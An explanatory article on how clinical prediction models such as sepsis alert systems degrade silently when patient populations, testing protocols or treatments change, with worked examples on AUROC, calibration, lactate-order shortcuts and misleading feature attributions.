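# Clinical prediction models when care or patients change: silent failure and misleading feature attribution

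## What does a clinical prediction model learn, and what can change after it is deployed?

A clinical prediction model is a rule that uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease, or will have an event such as death or readmission to hospital. The rule can be a regression score with a dozen terms or a neural network with many thousands of adjustable numbers. QRISK estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, PREDICT estimates survival with breast cancer, and several models score hospital patients around the clock for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One sepsis model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

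Every clinical prediction model learns patterns from the records of past patients, and those patterns partly reflect the care the patients received. After a model is deployed, laboratories adopt new tests, treatments improve, hospitals take over other hospitals, and committees redefine diseases. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, observed that health care still relied mainly on static, or "frozen", models, whose parameters stay fixed after deployment. A frozen model keeps producing plausible scores whether or not the patterns it learned still hold. The explanations that software shows beside the scores can also be wrong, sometimes for a different reason.

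### From old records to an alert

COMPOSER, a neural network for predicting sepsis built at the University of California San Diego, is a useful example because its developers have published both its training and its use at the bedside. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) used records from 515,720 patients in the emergency departments and intensive care units of two American academic medical centres, collected between 2016 and 2020. The model's inputs, or features, include vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses, current medication and the timing of measurements. Timing is a care-process signal, meaning that it reflects what staff did or suspected as well as the patient's physical condition.

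Training also needs an outcome for each patient, but hospital records don't contain the true moment at which sepsis began, so the team had to construct the outcome. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition the team used at the bedside. It requires a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, ordered close together, plus a rise of two or more points in a standard score of organ failure. The culture and antibiotics depend on a clinician suspecting infection, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected, cultured or treated counts as not having sepsis. Clinical habits at the time therefore affect both the features and the outcome in the training data.

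The developers trained the network on 80% of the patients from one hospital and kept the other 20% for testing, then tried it on later patients from the same hospital and on patients from the second one. During training, software adjusts the network's parameters until its risk estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The network can use any pattern that improves the fit, whether it comes from physiology (a failing circulation raises blood lactate) or from doctors' habits (they order a lactate test when they are already worried).

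In the emergency department, COMPOSER takes in new data every hour and produces a risk score for the onset of sepsis within the next four hours. A filter first sets aside cases too unlike the training data (out-of-distribution cases) and marks them "indeterminate". For the rest, the score triggers an alert if it exceeds a threshold. The team set this threshold to reach a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that four in five patients who develop sepsis trigger an alert. In earlier tests at that setting, only about one alert in five was for a patient with sepsis. The threshold can be changed. For COMPOSER's successor, which adds a language model that reads clinical notes in uncertain cases, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to catch more cases.

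The alert appears with the model's top reasons when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can reply that they suspect no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Over five months at two hospitals, the system raised about 235 alerts a month, and nurses chose to notify a doctor for just over half of them. Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5% died, compared with 11.4% in a statistical projection from earlier months. The study was not randomised, and the drop was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The evidence of benefit is therefore only suggestive, but it is a reason to care whether such a model keeps working.

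### Three measures of whether a model works

Ten invented patients are enough to explain the main performance measures. The third column shows the same risks halved, as a second, worse model might predict them.

| Patient | Estimated risk | Risk halved | Developed sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | yes |
| B | 60% | 30% | yes |
| C | 50% | 25% | no |
| D | 40% | 20% | yes |
| E | 20% | 10% | no |
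| F | 20% | 10% | no |
| G | 10% | 5% | no |
| H | 10% | 5% | no |
| I | 5% | 2.5% | no |
| J | 5% | 2.5% | no |

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the three patients with sepsis with each of the seven without gives 21 pairs. The model ranks 20 of them correctly and makes one error, placing D, who has sepsis, below C, who doesn't. The AUROC is therefore 20/21, or 0.95.

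Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them have the outcome. Ten patients are enough for only a very rough check. The risks in the second column add up to 3.0 expected cases, and three occurred, so the model is right on average.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts raised for patients who have the outcome. With a threshold of 40%, patients A to D trigger alerts and three of the four have sepsis, so the positive predictive value is 75%.

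When the risks are halved, the order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.95. But the model now predicts 1.5 cases where three occurred, and at the same 40% threshold only patient A triggers an alert. The positive predictive value rises to 100%, but the model misses two of the three patients with sepsis. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Dividing every risk from a cancer model by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for cancer surgery. The paper also gives a milder, real example. ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in a group of 894 women, yet 23% more of them had cancer than the model predicted. Surgeons often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which means accepting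 up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated. That reasoning only works if 10% of women with a predicted risk of 10% actually have cancer.

Some commercial scores are not meant to be read as risks. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 from the second version of Epic's sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which that model catches 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

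Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In the same study, the model had its highest AUROC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and only 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 26% of alerts were correct in Oregon, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more common in Oregon. In every 1,000 hospital visits analysed at MetroHealth, about 18 involved sepsis. The model caught 11 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. In Oregon, about 64 visits in 1,000 involved sepsis, and the model caught 38 of them and raised about 110 false alarms.

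A model's reported performance also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions, so two reports on the same model can differ greatly even when nothing in the hospital has changed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5% when the evaluation used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but they fell to 0.62 and 4% when it used every score the model produced.

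### Three ways for the data to move

Write X for a patient's features and Y for the outcome. The training records are a sample from the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome. It can be factored in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The middle expression multiplies the distribution of patient features, P(X), by the risk of the outcome for patients with given features, P(Y|X). A prediction model tries to estimate that risk. The right-hand expression multiplies how common the outcome is, P(Y), by the distribution of features among patients with and without it, P(X|Y). In each kind of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same expression stays the same.

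Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a model trained mostly on younger adults may be used on an older population, in which a 75-year-old with given readings has the same risk as before. The model's predicted risks remain correct if the training data included enough 75-year-olds. Its AUROC may still change. It may fall, for instance, if the new patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank.

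Under concept shift, the probability of an outcome given a patient's recorded characteristics, P(Y|X), changes. For example, after a new treatment is introduced, patients may die less often than earlier patients with the same recorded characteristics. The data may not record the cause of the shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, lists differences in standards of care between centres as one cause, and unrecorded factors that are more common in one group of patients than in another, such as tumour genetics, as another.

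Label shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common while patients with and without it look the same as before. The standard example is seasonal disease. Suppose an infection affects 5% of arrivals in summer and 10% in winter, with the same symptoms. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of infection rise by the same factor, here about 2.1, so a patient to whom the summer model gives a 20% risk has a real winter risk of about 35%. The ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same. Only calibration gets worse, and applying one correction to all patients fixes it. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) uniformly and predictably, whereas a new treatment may help some patients greatly and others not at all.

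Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that joint shifts, in which several factors change at once, are more common than not in health care. Changes in testing protocols show how hard it can be to classify a shift. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting shifts, classifies a changed laboratory protocol as covariate shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. A model receives only recorded values, so a change in what staff record, and when, can alter both the distribution of those values and the risk associated with them. If nurses begin to measure lactate in everyone, more patients have a lactate value, and having one no longer suggests that staff were worried about the patient. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed in the model's data,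 though no patient is more or less ill than before. The second analysis seems sounder for any model that uses care-process signals.

### Where the changes come from

The three types describe how the data changed, but not why. Butler and colleagues give the example of an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the investigators apply the usual remedy for covariate shift and give more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. This doesn't help, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient. The investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead. Butler and colleagues therefore also group shifts by origin, using three categories that they offer as a guide to thinking rather than as strict divisions.

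One source of change is the patient population, which may shift in age, ethnicity, wealth, severity of disease or route into care. A model built on hospital admissions may give wrong risks in general practice, where patients come earlier in the course of an illness and no doctor has yet selected them for referral. An administrative decision can change the population in a day. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Davis and colleagues followed a model that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In a typical month, 19 patients had to be flagged to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and the figure rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient it was still 22. The overall figure rose because the outcome was rarer among the added patients, not because the model had decayed.

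A second source of change is how institutions observe, select and treat patients. A model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic may receive self-reported weights after deployment. Two clinicians can score the same patient's level of consciousness differently, and a software update to a scanner can alter its images. This source also includes changes in treatment and in who gets tested. If a country widened lung cancer screening to people who have never smoked, doctors would find some tumours before the patients had lost much weight, and weight loss would become a weaker sign of the disease.

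The third origin is the definition of disease. In 2016 an international panel shifted the criteria for sepsis from signs of inflammation towards organ failure, which changed who counted as a case. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the standard international list until April 2020, so earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or respiratory distress. Dutta and colleagues applied three current definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same model scores. Under the three definitions, the share of visits with sepsis was 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85, respectively.

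Any of these changes can be slow or abrupt. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations on documenting health data, contrasts a gradual rise in life expectancy with the sudden fall in deaths after a vaccination campaign. A sudden jump is easier to notice than a drift of the same size over years.

### What a list of reasons means, and two ways for it to go wrong

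The "top reasons" on the nurse's screen are a feature attribution, which divides one prediction into contributions from each feature. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk, while the average for patients in the department is 5%. The attribution divides the 25-point difference among the features, perhaps 12 for lactate, 9 for heart rate, 6 for breathing rate and minus 2 for age. The patients used to calculate the average are the reference distribution, and a different comparison group would give different contributions. SHAP, the most common software method, averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

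Depending on how they are computed, feature attributions can describe only the model's arithmetic or also reflect how features are correlated among the people in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 Americans to train a simple model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. One way of computing the attributions gave body mass index no credit, because the model never used it. Another gave it some, because it is correlated with waist circumference and so carries information about what the model will predict. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who does not know which one was used can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

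People who complain of "incorrect feature attribution" may mean either of two errors. One is misplaced reliance, where the model gives weight to a feature that was linked to the outcome only under past conditions. The other is misleading attribution, where the explanation leads its reader to believe something false about the patient or about current care.

Butler and colleagues illustrate misplaced reliance with a hypothetical model that predicts severe dementia within two years. One of its features is a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In a clinic that prescribes the drug only in advanced cases, a prescription is a good sign that severe dementia is near. In a clinic that prescribes it at the first symptoms, the model would give high risks to people who may be years away from severe dementia. Real models have shown similar weaknesses. The first version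 of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as predictors, which Wong and colleagues count among the possible reasons for its poor results outside the company's own tests. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order.

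The dementia model's reliance on the prescription is misplaced, but an attribution could still describe that reliance accurately by ranking the prescription first. An engineer who read the ranking as a description of the model's arithmetic would learn where the fault lies.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case, in which the model predicts risk correctly but its explanation can mislead. In its example, a disease is linked to blood pressure but equally common at all ages. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading that is ordinary at 80 is a warning at 30, and a good model uses age to correct for this. Many attribution methods, including SHAP in its usual forms, will therefore assign some importance to age, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that the old and the young differ in their risk of the disease. Age does help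 predict the disease once blood pressure is known, so the attribution is justified in that sense, and the error comes from how the explanation is interpreted rather than from the model.

A model can also fail and have a misleading explanation at the same time. At the clinic that prescribes donepezil early, a doctor sees a high predicted risk of severe dementia, with "donepezil" as the main reason, and concludes from the prescription that the patient is close to severe decline. The model relies on a link that no longer holds, and the explanation leads the doctor to apply that link to the patient. Retraining the model without the drug would fix both errors here, but it would not help the doctor who was misled about age and blood pressure, because that doctor's model does not need fixing.

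## Why does a new testing or monitoring protocol mislead a model?

A new protocol misleads a frozen model because the model still treats a test order as a sign that a clinician is worried, even after staff have begun testing patients nobody is worried about. The harm depends on how heavily the model relies on such orders, and medical records contain many signs of clinicians' suspicion that a model can use.

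### How suspicion gets into the record

Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department breathing fast and looking grey. The nurse repeats the blood pressure after ten minutes instead of an hour, then fetches a doctor, who suspects an infection and immediately orders a lactate test. Nobody has typed the word "sepsis", but the record now contains a lactate order with an early timestamp and two blood pressure readings close together. The patient in the next bed, whom nobody is worried about, has one blood pressure reading and an empty lactate field.

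*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calls data "clinician-initiated" when they exist because a clinician made a decision about a particular patient. A test result is never clinician-initiated, because it reflects the patient's body, but a test order can be. A doctor who orders a white blood cell count in the middle of the night has probably seen something troubling, whereas a count that every patient on the ward gets each morning reflects no such judgement. When a screening protocol makes a deliberate order routine, the entry in the record can look exactly the same.

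Missing values can also help a model predict the outcome when whether a value is missing depends on the patient's condition. This is called informative missingness. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) studied 1,164 emergency patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, about half of whom had sepsis. Staff had sent no lactate test for 51% of the patients without sepsis, but for only 1% of those with it, so a missing lactate result was evidence against sepsis.

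Most models need a number in place of a missing test result. Prasad and colleagues cite an emergency-department sepsis model, with a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999 because in their experience this improved performance. High lactate is worrying, so this gave every patient without a lactate test an impossibly reassuring result.

Filling in missing test results with realistic values only partly hides which patients had which tests. The cancer model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses a separate neural network to fill in missing results, but some information about who had which test still reaches the predictor. Its developers ran control analyses to measure how much that information contributed.

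Sicker patients also tend to have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists rated as having life-threatening disease had five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated healthy.

### What the timing of a test predicts

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used a year of records from two Boston hospitals, covering 669,452 patients and 272 common laboratory tests, to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later. All the models included age, sex and race. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival. Patients with an order were usually less likely to survive, most clearly for blood gas tests. But they were more likely to survive for 22 tests, including cholesterol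 and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

White blood cell counts show how strongly the timing of a test can predict survival. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am, but among patients tested at 4 pm it was 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am, so even patients with a normal result at that hour had worried a doctor. The interval between tests was similarly predictive. Only 78.9% of patients survived if they had a normal count within a day of a previous test, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

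Agniel and colleagues then compared models that used a test's results with models that used its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Either kind of information improved the prediction for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Timing also predicted readmission within 30 days better than the result did for 56 of 70 tests.

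These models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time. A model that also had diagnoses and medication would probably depend less on the time of the test. Part of the 4 am effect arises because most people tested at that hour are already in hospital, and because some blood values have a daily rhythm. Still, the comparison helps explain why giving a model timestamps will improve its accuracy in testing. Agniel and colleagues advise that any model using such variables be updated as care changes.

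The meaning of a test's timing also depends on the circumstances. In *Delayed assessment of serum lactate in sepsis*, 6.8% of patients died when staff measured lactate within three hours of the first evidence of infection, compared with 24.7% when staff measured it later, although average lactate was almost the same in both groups. Here a late test was the bad sign, perhaps because staff had missed the illness at first or because the patient got worse later. A model learns whichever meaning was common in its training data.

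### A worked example: lactate orders before and after a protocol

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital and 100 of them have sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for 80 of the patients with sepsis and for 90 of the other 900. A model whose only input is whether the test was ordered learns a sepsis risk of 47% for patients with an order (80 of 170) and 2.4% for patients without one (20 of 830).

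Training rewards the model for using the order. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trace this to the usual objective of training, a small average error on past patients:

average loss = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the risk that the model gives patient i, and yᵢ records whether that patient had the outcome. The formula does not distinguish a failing circulation from a doctor's suspicion of one. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives all 1,000 patients a 10% risk has an average loss of 0.325, compared with 0.212 for a model that uses the order, so training will favour using the order.

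Yang and colleagues give two further reasons why a model would favor the shortcut. First, in the settings researchers have studied, neural networks tend to rely on simple features, sometimes over complex ones that predict better, and a yes-or-no order is about as simple as a feature can be. Second, the order sums up what an experienced clinician noticed at the bedside, much of which nobody records in a form a model can use.

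The hospital then introduces a screening protocol. Staff order lactate for 95 of the 100 patients with sepsis and for 540 of the other 900. The patients and the frozen model are unchanged, and any lactate order still triggers an alert.

| | Before the protocol | After the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who have an order | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other patients who have an order | 90 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
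| Predicted risk with an order | 47% | 47% |
| True risk with an order | 47% | 15% |
| Predicted risk without an order | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| True risk without an order | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Alerts | 170 | 635 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.675 |
| Mean predicted risk | 10% | 31% |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 10% | 10% |
| Average loss | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Under the protocol, the true risk of sepsis after an order falls to 95 in 635, or 15%. Before the protocol, an order was eight times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without (80% against 10%), so it raised the odds of sepsis from 1:9 to 8:9. Now it is only about 1.6 times as likely (95% against 60%).

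The AUROC compares each of the 100 patients with sepsis with each of the 900 others, which makes 90,000 pairs. Before the protocol, the model ranks 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs correctly. In another 23,400 pairs, both patients have the same predicted risk, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The AUROC is therefore 76,500 / 90,000 = 0.85. After the protocol, there are 95 × 360 = 34,200 correct pairs and 53,100 ties, so the AUROC falls to 60,750 / 90,000 = 0.675.

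Calibration worsens even more. The model gives 635 patients a risk of 47% and 365 patients a risk of 2.4%, so it predicts about 308 cases of sepsis when there are 100. Its average loss is now 0.44, which is worse than the 0.325 of a model that ignores the order and gives everyone a risk of 10%. Only the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert improves, from 80% to 95%, so a hospital that tracked this figure alone would think the model had got better.

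The risk given an order has changed while sepsis is as common as before, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift. The hospital could restore calibration by correcting the two predicted risks to 15% and 1.4%. But the AUROC would stay at 0.675, and the average loss would be 0.29, not much better than predicting 10% for everyone. Most of the information that the model used to get from doctors is gone from the order, and adjusting the model's numbers cannot restore it.

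A real model has many features, so one new protocol would usually mislead it less than this. Most of the newly tested patients will have normal lactate values, which should lower their predicted risk if the model also receives the result. But in the old records, normal values came from patients who had worried a doctor, as the white cell counts at 4 am did. A model trained on those records will therefore tend to overestimate the risk of a screened patient with a normal result.

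### A real change in lactate testing

Something similar to the first half of this example happened across the United States after October 2015, when the federal agency that runs Medicare began requiring hospitals to report whether they followed a set of steps for severe sepsis. The steps, known as SEP-1, include measuring lactate within three hours. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Between late 2013 and late 2017, the share who had a lactate test within a day of arrival rose from 55.1% to 76.7%. The patients were about as ill as before. Their median organ failure score was 4 both before and after the rule, and the share who died in hospital or left for a hospice was 20.3% before and 20.4% after.

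Testing was already becoming more common before SEP-1, so the rule explains only part of the rise. Rhee and colleagues did not study a prediction model, and they counted only patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Their figures therefore don't measure the increase in testing among other patients, which causes most of the harm in the lactate example. They do show that testing habits can change a great deal in four years while the severity of illness hardly changes.

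SEP-1 counts a lactate above 2 as a sign of organ failure, but the researchers left lactate out of their definition of sepsis because more testing would have increased the number of recorded cases over time. The lactate example leaves out this effect by keeping the number of sepsis cases at 100.

### How far clinicians' actions alone can take a model

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model can predict outcomes from little more than a record of what staff did. Their data, which Yang and colleagues cite to support their argument, came from the billing records of about 42.9 million hospitalisations at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A bill lists each test, drug and procedure, but no test results, vital signs or notes. A neural network predicted three outcomes from the first day's charges and basic facts about the patient and the admission. The researchers compared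 it with published models that used full medical records.

| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is indirect because the full-record models came from a different study, with 216,221 patients. It also put the charges model at a disadvantage, because that model used only data from before midnight on the first day, while the other models used a full 24 hours. A patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour of data to the charges model.

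Other details weaken the conclusion that models merely reuse clinicians' judgment. Age, type of admission and similar facts already accounted for most of the accuracy before the researchers added any charges. And one can infer a good deal about the disease, as well as the doctor's suspicion, from a bill that lists aspirin, heparin and two tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The study shows that a model using a record of clinicians' actions can be almost as accurate as one using the full record, but not that models with full records get their accuracy from those actions, although they could.

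A network trained only on patients with heart attacks predicted the outcomes of later heart-attack patients better than the network trained on all patients, despite having far fewer examples. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the same action means different things in different contexts, so it is harder for a model to infer what clinicians were thinking when it covers many contexts. A new protocol creates another such context within a single hospital.

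### Clinical presence shift

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (August 2025) formally defines the problem. "Clinical presence" is the pattern of contact between patients and the health system that determines what gets recorded. X is everything staff could measure about a patient, X* is what they do measure, O is the list of which items they measured, and E is the time since the last observation. A clinical presence shift changes P(E, O) but leaves P(X) and P(Y | X, E, O) the same. P(X*) and P(Y | X*) both change even though the patients stay the same.

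The condition that P(Y | X, E, O) stays the same is hard to meet. Suppose doctors order lactate partly because a patient looks grey, and X doesn't include the patient's colour. Then an order adds information about the outcome even when the rest of X is known. A screening protocol removes some of that information, so P(Y | X, E, O) changes. The definition fits the lactate example exactly only if X includes everything that made the doctors worry.

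The proposed remedy is a neural network called DeepJoint. It reads a patient's laboratory tests in sequence, along with indicators of which results are missing and the time between tests, and condenses them into a short list of numbers. It uses those numbers to predict survival, when the next test will take place and which tests staff will order. A summary used for all three predictions is meant to be less sensitive to small changes in testing habits. A mathematical result on networks with several tasks supports this, but only for extremely small changes, and the paper acknowledges that differences between real medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

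The experiment used 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, where testing differs somewhat between weekdays and weekends. For example, patients admitted on weekdays averaged 3.3 glucose tests on their first day, compared with 2.5 for those admitted at weekends. The researchers trained each model once on weekend patients and once on an equal number of weekday patients, then tested both versions on other weekend patients. The table gives the C-index, which is similar to the AUROC but used for survival times.

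| Model | What it knows about testing patterns | Trained on weekends | Trained on weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | Gaps and timing, which it also has to predict | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Feature | Gaps and timing | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| Count | Number of each test | 0.703 | 0.687 |
| Ignore | Nothing | 0.687 | 0.674 |

The Ignore model was less accurate than the other three in both versions, and it lost accuracy when it moved from weekdays to weekends. Many developers would expect it to transfer best, since it doesn't use testing patterns. The Count model had been the most accurate when the researchers mixed weekday and weekend patients at random, but it also lost accuracy when it moved from weekdays to weekends.

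These differences are small, and each figure in the table has a standard error of about 0.02. The reverse test, on the much larger group of weekday patients, gave clearer but mixed results. The Ignore model again lost more than DeepJoint (0.021 against 0.004), but another model that ignored timing, by averaging the results for each hour, lost no more than DeepJoint. Weekend patients were also more likely to die (15.2% against 12.7%), so testing habits were not the only difference between the groups. The experiment gives reason to doubt that leaving out care-process signals makes a model robust, but it provides no evidence that DeepJoint would perform well under a protocol that nearly quadruples the number of orders.

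### Why this is not data leakage

Data leakage means that developers train or test a model with information that would not be available at the moment of prediction. For example, a model might "predict" sepsis on Monday from a discharge code that a clerk enters on Friday. Its reported accuracy would not hold even on the first day of use. The lactate model has no leakage, because doctors place the order before the model makes its prediction and the order is already in the live record. The model does achieve its AUROC of 0.85 in use until the protocol changes.

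Yang and colleagues distinguish leakage from dependence on clinicians' judgement. Developers can find leakage by reconstructing the record as it stood at the time of each prediction and removing everything that came later. A model that depends on clinicians' judgement passes this check because all its data were recorded before the prediction. To find the dependence, developers have to ask why each piece of data exists and whether it would exist at the stage of care where the hospital wants to use the model. They also have to test the model on predictions made before any sign that staff suspected the disease, such as the first order for a culture. Deleting the orders from the inputs isn't enough, because staff who suspect the disease also take more physical measurements.

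*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "label leakage" differently, for predictions made after treatment has begun. Excluding these predictions lowered the AUROC of the first Epic sepsis model from 0.62 to 0.47. It is still worth distinguishing leakage, which is always a mistake, from the use of care-process signals, which can be a reasonable choice.

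### When care-process signals are legitimate predictors

The best case for using these signals is CONCERN, a warning system built on them. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, so they check the patient more often and write more comments. Other staff rarely look at those notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which gives the reasoning behind the system. CONCERN uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments to calculate an hourly risk score that the whole team can see, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains.

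Researchers tested the model in a randomised trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units that used the model, compared with 0.95% in the others. The model deliberately uses signs of a clinician's concern so that it can alert colleagues who may not know about it. A new protocol could still mislead the model. If a hospital told its nurses to assess every patient hourly, frequent assessments would no longer indicate concern.

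Care-process signals are also legitimate when the model's predictions don't have to add to what clinicians already know or detect an illness before they do. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using these signals to plan staffing and beds, and to estimate the prognosis of whole groups of patients. Agniel and colleagues add research on insurance claims, where a quick repeat of a test can stand in for an abnormal value because claims contain no test results. Yang and colleagues accept the signals for sorting patients by risk after doctors have recognised a problem, as long as care follows the same processes as in the evaluation. Each of these uses still needs a check when testing habits change.

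Models that use doctors' test orders as signals can do harm when they are meant to give early warning about patients whom nobody suspects of being ill. Prasad and colleagues describe an "awareness deadlock", in which a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no lactate test, the model predicts a low risk because the lactate is missing, and the low risk reassures the doctor. They infer this risk from how such models work and did not observe it in patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine the opposite error, in which a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules it out when the result is normal, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then look for a cause that doesn't exist.

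Prasad and colleagues also tried using only information that staff collect from nearly everyone on arrival. A model with age, sex and the first vital signs reached an AUROC of 0.77 in held-out patients. Adding three yes-or-no questions for staff and a note of any major chronic illness raised this to 0.83. Both figures are well below the 0.93 or more reported for the model that filled in missing values with −9,999, though the two studies used different patients, so the gap only roughly indicates how much performance is lost with the simpler approach. But the model with the questions held up fairly well in later patients at four hospitals, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83, even though a new record system and the SEP-1 rule had arrived in the meantime.

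## What happens when treatment improves, or when the model itself changes treatment?

Almost every patient in a hospital's records received some treatment, so a model trained on those records predicts risk under the treatment practices of the time. If treatment later improves, a model that isn't retrained will predict too many deaths. Retraining on newer records corrects this, but the new model can make a more dangerous error by giving a low risk to patients who are safe only because staff treat them. A model that influences treatment can cause both problems by itself.

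### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s an American research project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom about 11% died. Clinical experts chose 46 features from the patients' histories, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays.

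One of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the data was real. They explain it by the fact that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than others. A model that had learned this pattern might have recommended sending patients with asthma home, without the care that had protected them. The project's most accurate models, its neural networks, had presumably learned the same pattern. The team decided not to try them on patients because nobody could see what else they had learned.

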